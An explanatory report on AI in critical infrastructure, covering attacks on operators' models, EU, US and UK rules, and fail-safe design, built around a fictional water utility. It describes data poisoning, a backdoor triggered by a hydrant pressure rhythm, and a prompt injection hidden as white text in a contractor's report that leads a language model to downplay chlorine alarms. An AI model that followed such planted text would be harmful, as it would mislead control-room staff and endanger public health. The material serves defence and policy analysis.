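# Adversarial Testing and Supply Chain Verification for AI in Critical Infrastructure

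## How is AI used in critical infrastructure, and how can it be attacked?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm society, such as electricity, water, transport, telecoms, health care and banking. The organisations that run these services, called operators, have automated their plants for decades, mostly with fixed rules that one engineer wrote and another can read. They are now adding more artificial intelligence (AI), which here means models that learn their behaviour from data. Some models forecast demand for power, some predict when a generator will fail, and some answer technicians' questions about manuals. Many are pretrained, meaning that someone else has already trained them, and the operator or its supplier uses them as they are or trains them further for a new task.

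Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to running the US power grid, transport and communications networks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle to contain. They think the stakes are higher this time. A bank's failed model may send a customer a needless fraud alert, but a utility's failed control system can cut off power or water.

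The models fall into two broad classes. Predictive AI takes in data and returns a label or a number, such as "this pump is failing". Generative AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text, images or code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted that predictive systems still dominated industrial use, though generative ones were gaining.

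### Operational technology

Operators run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles information, such as email, billing and payroll. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical processes. A typical OT device is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers according to a stored program.

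Unlike a corrupted billing database, a corrupted controller can physically injure people. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies, warns that intruders who reach these controllers could manipulate emergency shutdown systems or force equipment to run outside its design limits.

Timing is stricter too. A relay that protects a power line has a fraction of a second to open a breaker, and a correct answer that arrives late is useless. In their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in six other countries say that AI systems may not meet such deadlines. They also say that much OT equipment is old and lacks the standard data formats and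 computing power that AI needs.

Industrial systems are also harder to patch than office servers, because a water works cannot simply stop treating water while someone installs an update. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) lists the danger of such shutdowns among the reasons industrial machines stay insecure, along with ageing equipment and devices exposed to the open internet. In July 2026 hackers compromised hundreds of US water treatment facilities. Dragos, an industrial security firm, later found that they had hit thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, some of them with malware its researchers called unsophisticated.

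Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a NIST note announcing a future guide for operators, also list some of the sector's demands on any new component. It should behave deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output. It should also degrade gracefully when conditions worsen, and fail into a safe state. Language models have trouble with determinism because their engineers usually build in some randomness to vary the replies.

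### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a ladder of levels that starts at the sensors and ends at the office. CISA and its partners matched uses of AI to each level:

| Level | What sits there | A use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Mostly a source of data: the readings serve to train predictive models |
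| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | A small pretrained model on the controller flags abnormal readings or balances load |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and screens for one process or line | A model picks up early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past measurements | A model predicts which machines will need maintenance |
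| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and company-wide analysis | A language model or AI agent speeds up paperwork between engineers and managers |

Predictive models therefore sit mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often working on data that the operator has exported from the plant. This separation makes sense because an output at level 1 can move a machine within seconds, and language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

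The division may not last. Sheh and Stanley include agents that respond autonomously to cyber incidents among their examples of AI that operators may come to use. Such an agent could run on a language model in the office network and cut off a controller on the plant floor. Operators can also acquire AI without really choosing to, because equipment vendors now build it into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work.

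### A water utility with two AI components

Take a fictional water utility that pumps treated water through mains to a town.

Its first AI component is a detector in the pumping station. Every minute, the detector classifies the latest readings from pressure sensors along the mains as normal or as a burst. If it detects a burst, it can stop the pumps without human approval, because a broken main can flood a street before a supervisor can respond. The detector sits at level 2 of the Purdue model and connects to the pump controllers at level 1. An equipment vendor built it from an open-weight model, which is a pretrained model whose numerical parameters (weights) can be downloaded. The vendor trained this model further on pressure records and sold the result to the utility as part of a pump control package.

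The second component is a language model on a cloud company's servers. Control room staff ask it questions, and it gives advice based on alarm logs, operating procedures and contractors' reports. It has no direct control over the valves, but a tired shift worker can move one on its advice.

Both components can cause trouble without an attacker. CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real events. The detector gives one verdict a minute, or 525,600 a year. Suppose the town has ten real bursts a year and the detector catches all of them, but wrongly reports a burst in one normal minute out of 10,000. It would then stop the pumps about 53 times a year for false alarms and ten times for real bursts, so roughly five stops in six would be false despite the low error rate. Each false stop lowers the pressure in the mains, which can let dirty groundwater seep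 in.

The detector can also become less accurate over time, which engineers call drift. If the town adds a housing estate, for example, the morning pressure pattern no longer matches the patterns in the training data, and the detector makes more mistakes.

### Safety, security and resilience

Functional safety means that a system does not hurt people or damage property, even when part of it breaks. Security protects information and the systems that hold it, so that only authorized people can read or change the information and it is available when they need it. Resilience is a service's ability to resist a failure or attack, keep running in reduced form, and recover.

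A safety controller can have functional safety without security or resilience. It is a PLC that shuts a process down when a reading passes a limit, and its makers design it to do the same if a wire breaks or a chip fails. If a water utility leaves the controller on the internet with the factory password, an intruder can raise the limit, so the controller is not secure. The Siemens models that NSA listed as targets in August 2026 include safety controllers. If the utility also has no second source of water, the town loses its water when the controller shuts the pumps down as designed, so the service is not resilient.

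In the July attacks, by contrast, hackers locked staff out of the systems that run the water supply in several Minnesota municipalities. This was a clear security failure, but NPR reported no evidence of dangerous effects on the supply. The towns switched to backup supplies or told residents to boil their water.

With AI, a system can also be secure but unsafe. Even if nobody has tampered with the utility's detector, it could stop the pumps while a fire crew is drawing water from the mains.

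### Attacks on an operator's AI

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leave ordinary break-ins, such as stealing the password to a utility's cloud account, to conventional cybersecurity. They sort the attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs that serve the attacker's purpose, or extract private information. For generative AI, the classification adds misuse, which means getting around the developer's limits on the model.

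In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker alters the model's input, usually only slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. Let *f* be the model and *x* a genuine input. The attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than some small bound *ε*, that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) the answer the attacker wants. Researchers have altered images so that vision models mistook stop signs for speed limit signs. At the water utility, *x* is a set of pressure readings and *ε* could be the normal noise of the sensors. An attacker who controls some of the sensors, or the radio link that carries their signals, can shift the readings by less than that noise to make the detector report a burst that never happened or miss a real one.

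Data poisoning comes earlier, when an attacker corrupts part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, the vendor might retrain the detector every year on records from the utility's historian. An intruder in that database could relabel a few dozen bursts at one junction as normal, so that next year's detector misses bursts there. Poisoning can also degrade a model's overall performance, but the vendor would probably notice that in routine testing. Targeted poisoning is harder to catch because the model still does well on nearly everything else.

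A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker usually plants the trigger in some of the training examples and later presents it to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input. For the detector, controlling the later input could be easy. If the trigger were a certain rhythm in the water pressure, someone could produce it by opening and closing a hydrant, with no access to the utility's network.

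The attacker may also change the model itself instead of the data, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. This is a particular concern when a model passes through several organisations, as the detector's model did when it went from developer to vendor to utility. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pretrained models.

Prompt injection is the characteristic attack on language models. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The attack is indirect if the text is in a web page, email or file, because the attacker never interacts with the model. Suppose a contractor's inspection report contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any AI that processes the file to describe low-chlorine alarms as a known sensor fault. Weeks later such an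 alarm sounds, a shift worker asks the language model about it, and the model advises waiting for a technician.

Two other types of attack require only the ability to query the model. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that take the model unusually long to process. Flooding the language model with these inputs during an emergency could delay its replies to the control room. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to work out its internal behavior, for instance by feeding readings to a copy of the detector until its thresholds become clear.

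Extraction matters partly because knowing more about a system makes the other attacks stronger. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query it, and call everything in between gray-box. Attacks on the detector are gray-box from the start, because anybody can download the open-weight model it is built on and practise on that, though the vendor's further training stays private.

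Engineers mostly adopt a defence against any of these attacks because it appears to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat it. They rely on this evidence because nobody has proofs of security for the learning algorithms in wide use comparable to those for some ciphers, which cryptographers can prove secure under stated conditions.

### AI as the attacker's tool

Attackers can also use AI to break into systems that contain no AI. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an announcement of 5 December, describes largely automated campaigns that have hit organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces the wording to an executive order. Some of the attackers used ARTEX,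 a framework for autonomous penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). The FBI tells defenders to look for rapid activity, such as bursts of network traffic, failed requests that are modified and resent almost at once, and new accounts that appear within seconds. It did not say who was responsible. The stages of intrusion it lists run from reconnaissance to data theft and do not include sabotage of physical equipment.

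The FBI's recommendations are standard security work, such as fixing vulnerabilities and watching for suspicious traffic, and a utility without AI needs them just as much. Testing the water utility's detector for evasion would do little against this kind of intruder, and a better firewall would not remove a backdoor that was in the detector's weights when the vendor delivered it.

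## Which requirements are law, and which are advice?

A water utility in the European Union that installs the burst detector already has legal duties concerning it, because EU cybersecurity law covers almost all of a utility's digital systems. Some duties also depend on whether a government has put the utility on a list, which the government does not have to publish. A utility in the United States that installs the same detector has mostly advice to follow.

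An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while an EU directive requires member states to pass national laws that bind companies. Technical standards are voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires them. A US executive order instructs federal agencies, so it affects private companies mostly through what those agencies then do.

Of the binding instruments in the table below, only the EU AI Act sets rules specifically for AI in infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules a few days before they were due to take effect.

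| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Binding through national law | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive (EU) | Operators on a member state's list of critical entities, in 11 sectors | Binding through national law | Lists due by 17 July 2026 |
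| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and their most important technology suppliers | Binding | 17 January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software | Binding | Mostly 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Annex III point 2 (EU) | Providers and deployers of AI safety components in certain infrastructure | Binding | 2 December 2027 |
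| AI Act, Annex I (EU) | Providers and deployers of AI safety components in regulated products | Binding | 2 August 2028 |
| Draft guidelines on high-risk classification (EU) | Providers, deployers and authorities | Advice | Draft of 19 May 2026 |
| NERC CIP standards (US) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage power grid | Binding | First set approved in 2008 |
| Joint guidance on AI in OT (US and six other countries) | Critical infrastructure operators | Advice | 3 December 2025 |
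| NIST critical infrastructure profile (US) | Operators and their suppliers | Voluntary | Concept note of 7 April 2026 |
| Executive order on AI and cybersecurity (US) | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies only | 2 June 2026 |
| NIS Regulations (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital firms | Binding | 10 May 2018 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | The same, plus data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers | Binding once in force | First reading 12 November 2025 |
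| AI cyber security code, later ETSI EN 304 223 (UK, Europe) | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary | Code January 2025, standard December 2025 |

### EU law that applies with or without AI

NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important services. It covers energy, transport, health, water, digital infrastructure and 13 other sectors, and applies mostly to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must take proportionate measures to protect their network and information systems, which include any device that automatically processes digital data. The utility's detector is therefore covered, and the utility must also manage the risks of relying on a language model hosted on someone else's servers. Member states were slow to pass the national laws NIS2 requires, and in May 2025, more than six months after the deadline, the European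 Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

The CER Directive covers threats other than cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and pandemics. It binds only the operators that a member state has identified as critical. Their main duties begin ten months after the state notifies them, so an operator identified at the July 2026 deadline has until about mid-2027. Critical operators also count as "essential" under NIS2 whatever their size, which brings closer supervision and higher fines.

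Financial firms follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act instead of NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, so a vendor of pump controllers will have to meet it before selling them in the EU. The Omnibus restates a rule that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

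None of these laws prescribes a particular test for a machine-learning model, so operators have to work out for themselves what protection against data poisoning is proportionate.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and high-risk is its strictest category short of a ban. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. These duties include managing the system's risks, documenting how it works, and making it accurate, robust and secure. The operator, which the Act calls a deployer, has fewer duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU, so an American vendor that sells its detector to a Dutch utility has the same duties as a European provider.

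Annex III lists uses of AI that are high-risk in themselves. Its point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This is much narrower than what people usually call critical infrastructure. It leaves out hospitals and banks, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude oil pipelines. AI in trains and aircraft can count as high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI safety component of a product covered by one of those laws is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product's safety.

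The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the Annex I duties by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus treats machinery, a category that includes many pumps, separately. The Commission must write AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. A vendor that sells its detector as a safety component for a pump may therefore have to read both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

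### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the new date stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption applies to a whole type and model. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), one lawful sale before the deadline therefore exempts later units of the same type and model. If the vendor sells its first detector in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

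It is unclear whether a detector that the vendor retrains every year is still identical, because the Omnibus does not define a significant change. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the original AI Act equates it with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment of the system and that affects compliance. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Retraining on another year of pressure records looks like maintenance and replacing the underlying open-weight model looks like a new design, but many updates will fall in between. A vendor that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to call those updates maintenance, or to put off an improvement that might make it lose the exemption.

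Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. This rule seems to cover a town that runs its water works as a municipal department, but not a utility with private shareholders. It is less clear whether it covers a company owned by the town.

### What makes a system high-risk

The classification depends mainly on the term "safety component", which the Omnibus partly redefined. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only make a service more efficient or convenient do not qualify, unless their failure would be dangerous.

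Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes this as a narrower test. The part about purpose is narrower, but the part about dangerous failure was already in the Act and remains. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The program is a safety component because a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even if its maker thinks of it as a way to save money.

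The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) apply the test to infrastructure more strictly. The Commission published them on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, and it does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Even the final version will be advice. The Commission acknowledges in the part on general principles that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

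Under the draft, an AI system in infrastructure is a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and so protects people from injury or property from damage. The European Commission lists six ways of doing this:

- detecting dangerous situations;
- detecting a need for maintenance that would be dangerous to neglect;
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal;
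- controlling or limiting possible harm;
- mitigating the consequences, for example with an automatic safe stop;
- supervising another system that does any of these.

Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise fall outside Annex III. Human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, so a vendor cannot take a system out of the category by adding a person who approves its outputs. The Act has a filter for minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human assessment, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects it to matter little here, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a minor task (*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026).

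The Commission adds that the system is high-risk only if the operator using it is a critical entity under the CER Directive. McCann FitzGerald notes that the same system falls outside the rules if any other operator uses it.

This condition seems open to challenge. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the CER Directive, which defines it as any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service, without referring to a government's list. The condition is also awkward for vendors, who have to classify a detector before selling it and may not know which customers are on the list. The Commission replies that vendors are free to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that a critical operator can demand this in its tender documents without revealing its status.

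The draft's examples are not very consistent. On its AI Act website, the European Commission says an anomaly detector for electricity grids lacks a safety function, because a human checks the anomalies and the tool only informs the decision. Yet the Commission's high-risk examples, as listed by McCann FitzGerald, include an anomaly detector that monitors critical grid functions such as load distribution and shutdown procedures, and the Commission describes that one as supporting decisions too. Detecting worn parts is one of the six safety functions, but the predictive maintenance tools in the road and gas examples are not high-risk, because other safeguards stay in place. A tool that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges is high-risk, even though the Commission says the bridges can be managed without it.

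One example is also hard to reconcile with the Omnibus. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts grid imbalances could affect grid stability and then the electricity supply, but it still puts the system outside the high-risk category for lack of a direct link to harm. The draft predates the final Omnibus, which classifies systems as safety components if their failure "would endanger health and safety". A court might well find that a blackout endangers health. The Commission could defend its example by arguing that "would" requires a more direct link than a forecast that misleads a trader into a bad bet, which then strains the grid.

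### The water utility under this test

If the utility is on the CER list, its detector looks high-risk. It watches for bursts that could flood a street and can stop the pumps, which matches at least two of the six functions. It is also similar to the Commission's example of a high-risk system in water supply, an AI pressure sensor in a water pressure monitoring system.

The vendor has one decent counterargument, based on the Commission's statement that an assessment should take into account any backup system that could prevent the harm. If the utility also has a simple cut-off that stops the pumps whenever pressure falls below a fixed limit, the vendor could say that the cut-off protects the street and the detector only stops the pumps sooner. Oddly, a careful operator would then take its AI out of the high-risk category by installing a good backup. The argument probably fails here anyway,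 because the cut-off helps when the detector misses a burst but doesn't prevent false alarms. Stopping the pumps on a false alarm can draw dirty groundwater into the mains, which by itself endangers health.

The language model is probably not high-risk as the utility uses it. It uses logs and manuals to answer questions, and the Commission's examples of systems that are not high-risk include a tool that technicians use to consult a user guide for network maintenance. Bad advice about a chlorine alarm could still hurt people, though, and the part of the definition about dangerous failure does not require the AI to act by itself. The classification may depend on how the cloud company presents its product. According to William Fry, the draft treats a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses if those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and a disclaimer in the terms of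 service does not help if the marketing suggests otherwise.

The utility could also change the result itself. Under the AI Act, a deployer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. If the control room connects the language model to the detector and uses it to select which burst warnings to suppress, the Commission would assess the two as one system. The utility might then be responsible for documenting a model whose internals it has never seen.

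### Tools used only for cybersecurity

Recital 55 of the AI Act says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The European Commission applies this to honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and to tools that detect unauthorised access. On its website, it adds an AI monitor for electricity grids' communication networks, noting that it works independently of the grid's control systems.

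An incident-response agent that can disconnect a pump controller is a cybersecurity tool by purpose, so recital 55 supports treating it as outside the high-risk category, but its mistakes could cut off a town's water supply. Recitals help courts interpret EU laws but cannot override the articles, and the article on dangerous failure makes no exception for cybersecurity. An operator that gives a security agent control over OT would be unwise to rely on the recital alone.

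### United States

The best-known American advice on AI in plants is the joint guidance cited above for its account of OT risks. Three US agencies (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI) wrote it with one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether there is a real case for using it in OT, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents, but the agencies say operators can also apply it to older statistical models.

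The agencies "encourage" operators to act on the principles. In its press release, NSA (2025) was slightly firmer, saying operators "should" follow them, and summarised the advice as using AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. Neither wording creates a legal duty, and operators face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

NIST's planned profile will also be voluntary. It will apply the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for handling AI risks, to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley want it to help operators tell suppliers what they need in terms suppliers can act on, and to reconcile definitions that differ between AI and industrial engineering. Their aims also include stronger protection against adversarial attacks at every stage of a system's life. In April 2026 the plan was two pages long, and NIST was still asking operators which parts of the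 existing guidance contradicted each other.

The White House's fact sheet on the executive order of 2 June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists no measures on testing the AI that operators put into their own plants. Judging by the fact sheet, the order treats AI mainly as a means of attack and defence. It sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily work with the government to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It also creates a voluntary framework under which developers of the most capable models give the government early access for trusted partners. The fact sheet mentions "binding operational directives", but these bind federal agencies, while rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get easier access to AI security tools. The order also states that it does not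 authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

The power grid has binding cybersecurity rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, grid companies must comply or face fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover areas such as access control, software changes and supplier security. NERC did not write them for AI, and they contain no requirements on training data or manipulated inputs.

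NERC's standards can still cover an AI system. The central test is whether a device's failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. A model that opens breakers would meet this test, but one that forecasts next week's demand would not. Under the definition, companies must also ignore redundancy when they judge the harm, the reverse of the Commission's approach to backups. NERC's approach seems better suited to attacks, since an intruder who can disable one device may be able to disable its backup too.

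The CIP standards apply to the high-voltage grid and leave out most local distribution. American water utilities have much less to comply with. Under a 2018 law, those serving more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including electronic systems, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so. In 2023 the EPA also tried to have states check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the plan within the year after several states and water associations sued.

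### United Kingdom

British operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure have binding duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which came from NIS2's predecessor. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these duties to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. It would also raise the largest fines to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bill was introduced in the House of Commons in November 2025 and had its second reading in January 2026. Even after royal assent, many of the duties would need further regulations before anybody has to comply. Like NIS2, the Bill covers network and information systems in general and has no separate regime for AI.

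For AI itself, the UK government chose a voluntary code, the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Published in January 2025, it has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. The government then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which made it the basis of a technical specification and later of a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary. Following it does not help a provider prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because it is not one of the "harmonised" standards prepared for that purpose.

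### Is delay justified, and is advice enough?

The case for delaying the AI Act rests largely on those harmonised standards. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, the detector's vendor has to decide for itself what "robust" means for a model that reads pressure sensors, and the authorities may disagree. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, which covers how providers organise quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

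Many national authorities were not ready either. The European Union concluded in the Omnibus that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than it could justify. The firm William Fry calls the Commission's reasoning defensible, but also sees a mixed signal in its publishing detailed guidance the same week it postponed the rules that guidance explains. The firm adds that companies that wait until 2027 to start will probably not finish in time.

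The objection to the delay is stronger for infrastructure than for most other uses of AI because industrial equipment often runs for 20 years. The exemption for existing models means that every system that reaches the market during the extra 16 months can stay outside the Act for as long as its design does not change, so the delay may last much longer for a particular pumping station. Vendors also have a reason to get one unit of each model onto the market before December 2027. The legislators could have postponed the duties and still set a final date for older systems, as they did for public authorities.

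Voluntary guidance can be issued faster than binding rules. Nine agencies in seven countries have agreed on advice that covers AI agents, which few plants use yet. By contrast, the US energy regulator ordered a new CIP standard on monitoring traffic inside grid companies' networks in January 2023, approved it in June 2025, and gave the first companies until 2028 to comply. If a rule about AI took five years, the technology would be quite different by the time companies had to comply. Cost matters too, since a small utility that spends its budget on documenting a model may have less left for replacing the factory passwords on its controllers.

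Operators with security staff are the most likely to read 25 pages of advice on AI, but they probably need it least. A utility that ignores the advice saves money, while its customers bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. That is the usual argument for regulation, and the July 2026 attacks on American water systems support it somewhat. They do not prove it, because a utility with no security staff would also struggle to comply with a law, and might need money or outside help more than a new obligation.

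The line between law and advice is also less firm than it looks in the table. NIS2 requires operators to take account of the state of the art and relevant standards when choosing security measures. If a European utility is attacked through its AI, its supervisor can ask why it ignored well-known official advice. In Germany, the supervisor for most sectors is the Federal Office for Information Security, one of the nine agencies that wrote the joint guidance.

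## How must the service keep running when the AI fails?

EU law and official guidance both assume that an operator's AI will sometimes fail. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 15(4) of the AI Act will require providers to make new high-risk systems as resilient as possible against errors and faults, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers may do this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan.

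The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning while in use to limit feedback loops, in which a system's wrong outputs shape the data it later learns from. For example, a continuously learning burst detector could wrongly report a burst and stop the pumps. The pressure would drop, and the system would then learn from that drop as an example of a burst.

Article 15(4) does not specify how fast a backup must take over or how well it must work. The joint guidance on AI in OT is more detailed, though it is only advice. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have non-AI automation or a manual procedure to fall back on when the AI fails or someone switches it off. They also recommend several controls between the model and the machinery, so that operators need the fallback less often.

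### Controls between the model and the machinery

CISA prefers designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI never has to connect to the network to fetch it. The water utility could copy its alarm logs every minute over a one-way outbound link to a server in the office network, and let the language model read the copy. An intruder who took over the cloud company's servers would then have no path to the pumps. The burst detector can't work this way because it has to send commands to the pump controllers.

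For systems like the detector, the operator can set safe operating bounds. A pump's bounds might be a minimum and maximum speed and a limit on how quickly the speed may change. The pump controller can enforce these bounds with a few lines of fixed logic, so any command from the model that falls outside them has no effect.

Bounds do not catch a command that is permissible but mistaken, such as an ordinary stop at a bad moment. This is one reason CISA tells operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. If a system only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Systems that control equipment directly need more caution, because a problem can escalate before anybody notices. CISA suggests requiring a person to step in at set points, for instance when a second sensor's reading conflicts with the model's output.

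Human approval is worth little if the approver knows only what the AI told them. This complicates CISA's advice to keep language models out of safety decisions. When a shift worker asks the water utility's language model about a low-chlorine alarm and follows its advice, the worker has formally made the decision, but the model's answer may have determined it. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate instrument or their own senses. The shift worker could test a water sample with a hand-held kit before deciding to wait for a technician.

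Operators should also decide in advance when they will stop relying on the AI. CISA advises them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of performance. Without a threshold, staff have to argue during an incident about whether the model has become bad enough to switch off, possibly with a vendor who says it hasn't.

The operator needs records to know whether the model has crossed a threshold. CISA wants operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so investigators can tell its commands from a person's. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

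The logs also help reveal drift. CISA's example is statistical process control, which factories have long used to spot machines going out of adjustment. Suppose the detector gives each minute a burst score from 0 to 100 and reports a burst above 90. In its first year, the weekly average score is 12, with a standard deviation of 1. The utility could investigate any week whose average is below 9 or above 15, which is more than three standard deviations from 12. Such a week would show that something had changed, but staff would still have to find out whether the cause was a new housing estate, a faulty sensor or an intruder.

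### Why most alarms can be false

How many of a detector's alarms are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal periods, and one period in 10,000 contains a fault. Out of a million periods:

| | Periods | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
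| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for the probability of a fault *F* given an alarm *A*:

*P*(*F* | *A*) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate. But a device that always reported "normal" would be 99.99% accurate, so overall accuracy is almost useless for comparing detectors of rare events. Catching the last 1% of faults would add only one real alarm to the 10,098. The false alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before even half the alarms were real. The water utility's detector in the earlier example had that rate, and five in six of its stops were still false because bursts were rarer there.

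If each period is a minute, the detector in the table raises about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take a shift worker well over two hours a day. A worker who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, and could understandably learn to do so. CISA warns that false alarms distract staff and lead to further human error, so a bad detector can leave control room staff less attentive than they would be without one.

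Automatic shutdown would be even worse. If each false alarm stopped the pumps for half an hour, the pumps would be idle for about seven hours a day. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the harm a shutdown would prevent during a real burst, and *C* the harm from a needless shutdown. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *p* at about 1%, *L* would have to be roughly 100 times *C*.

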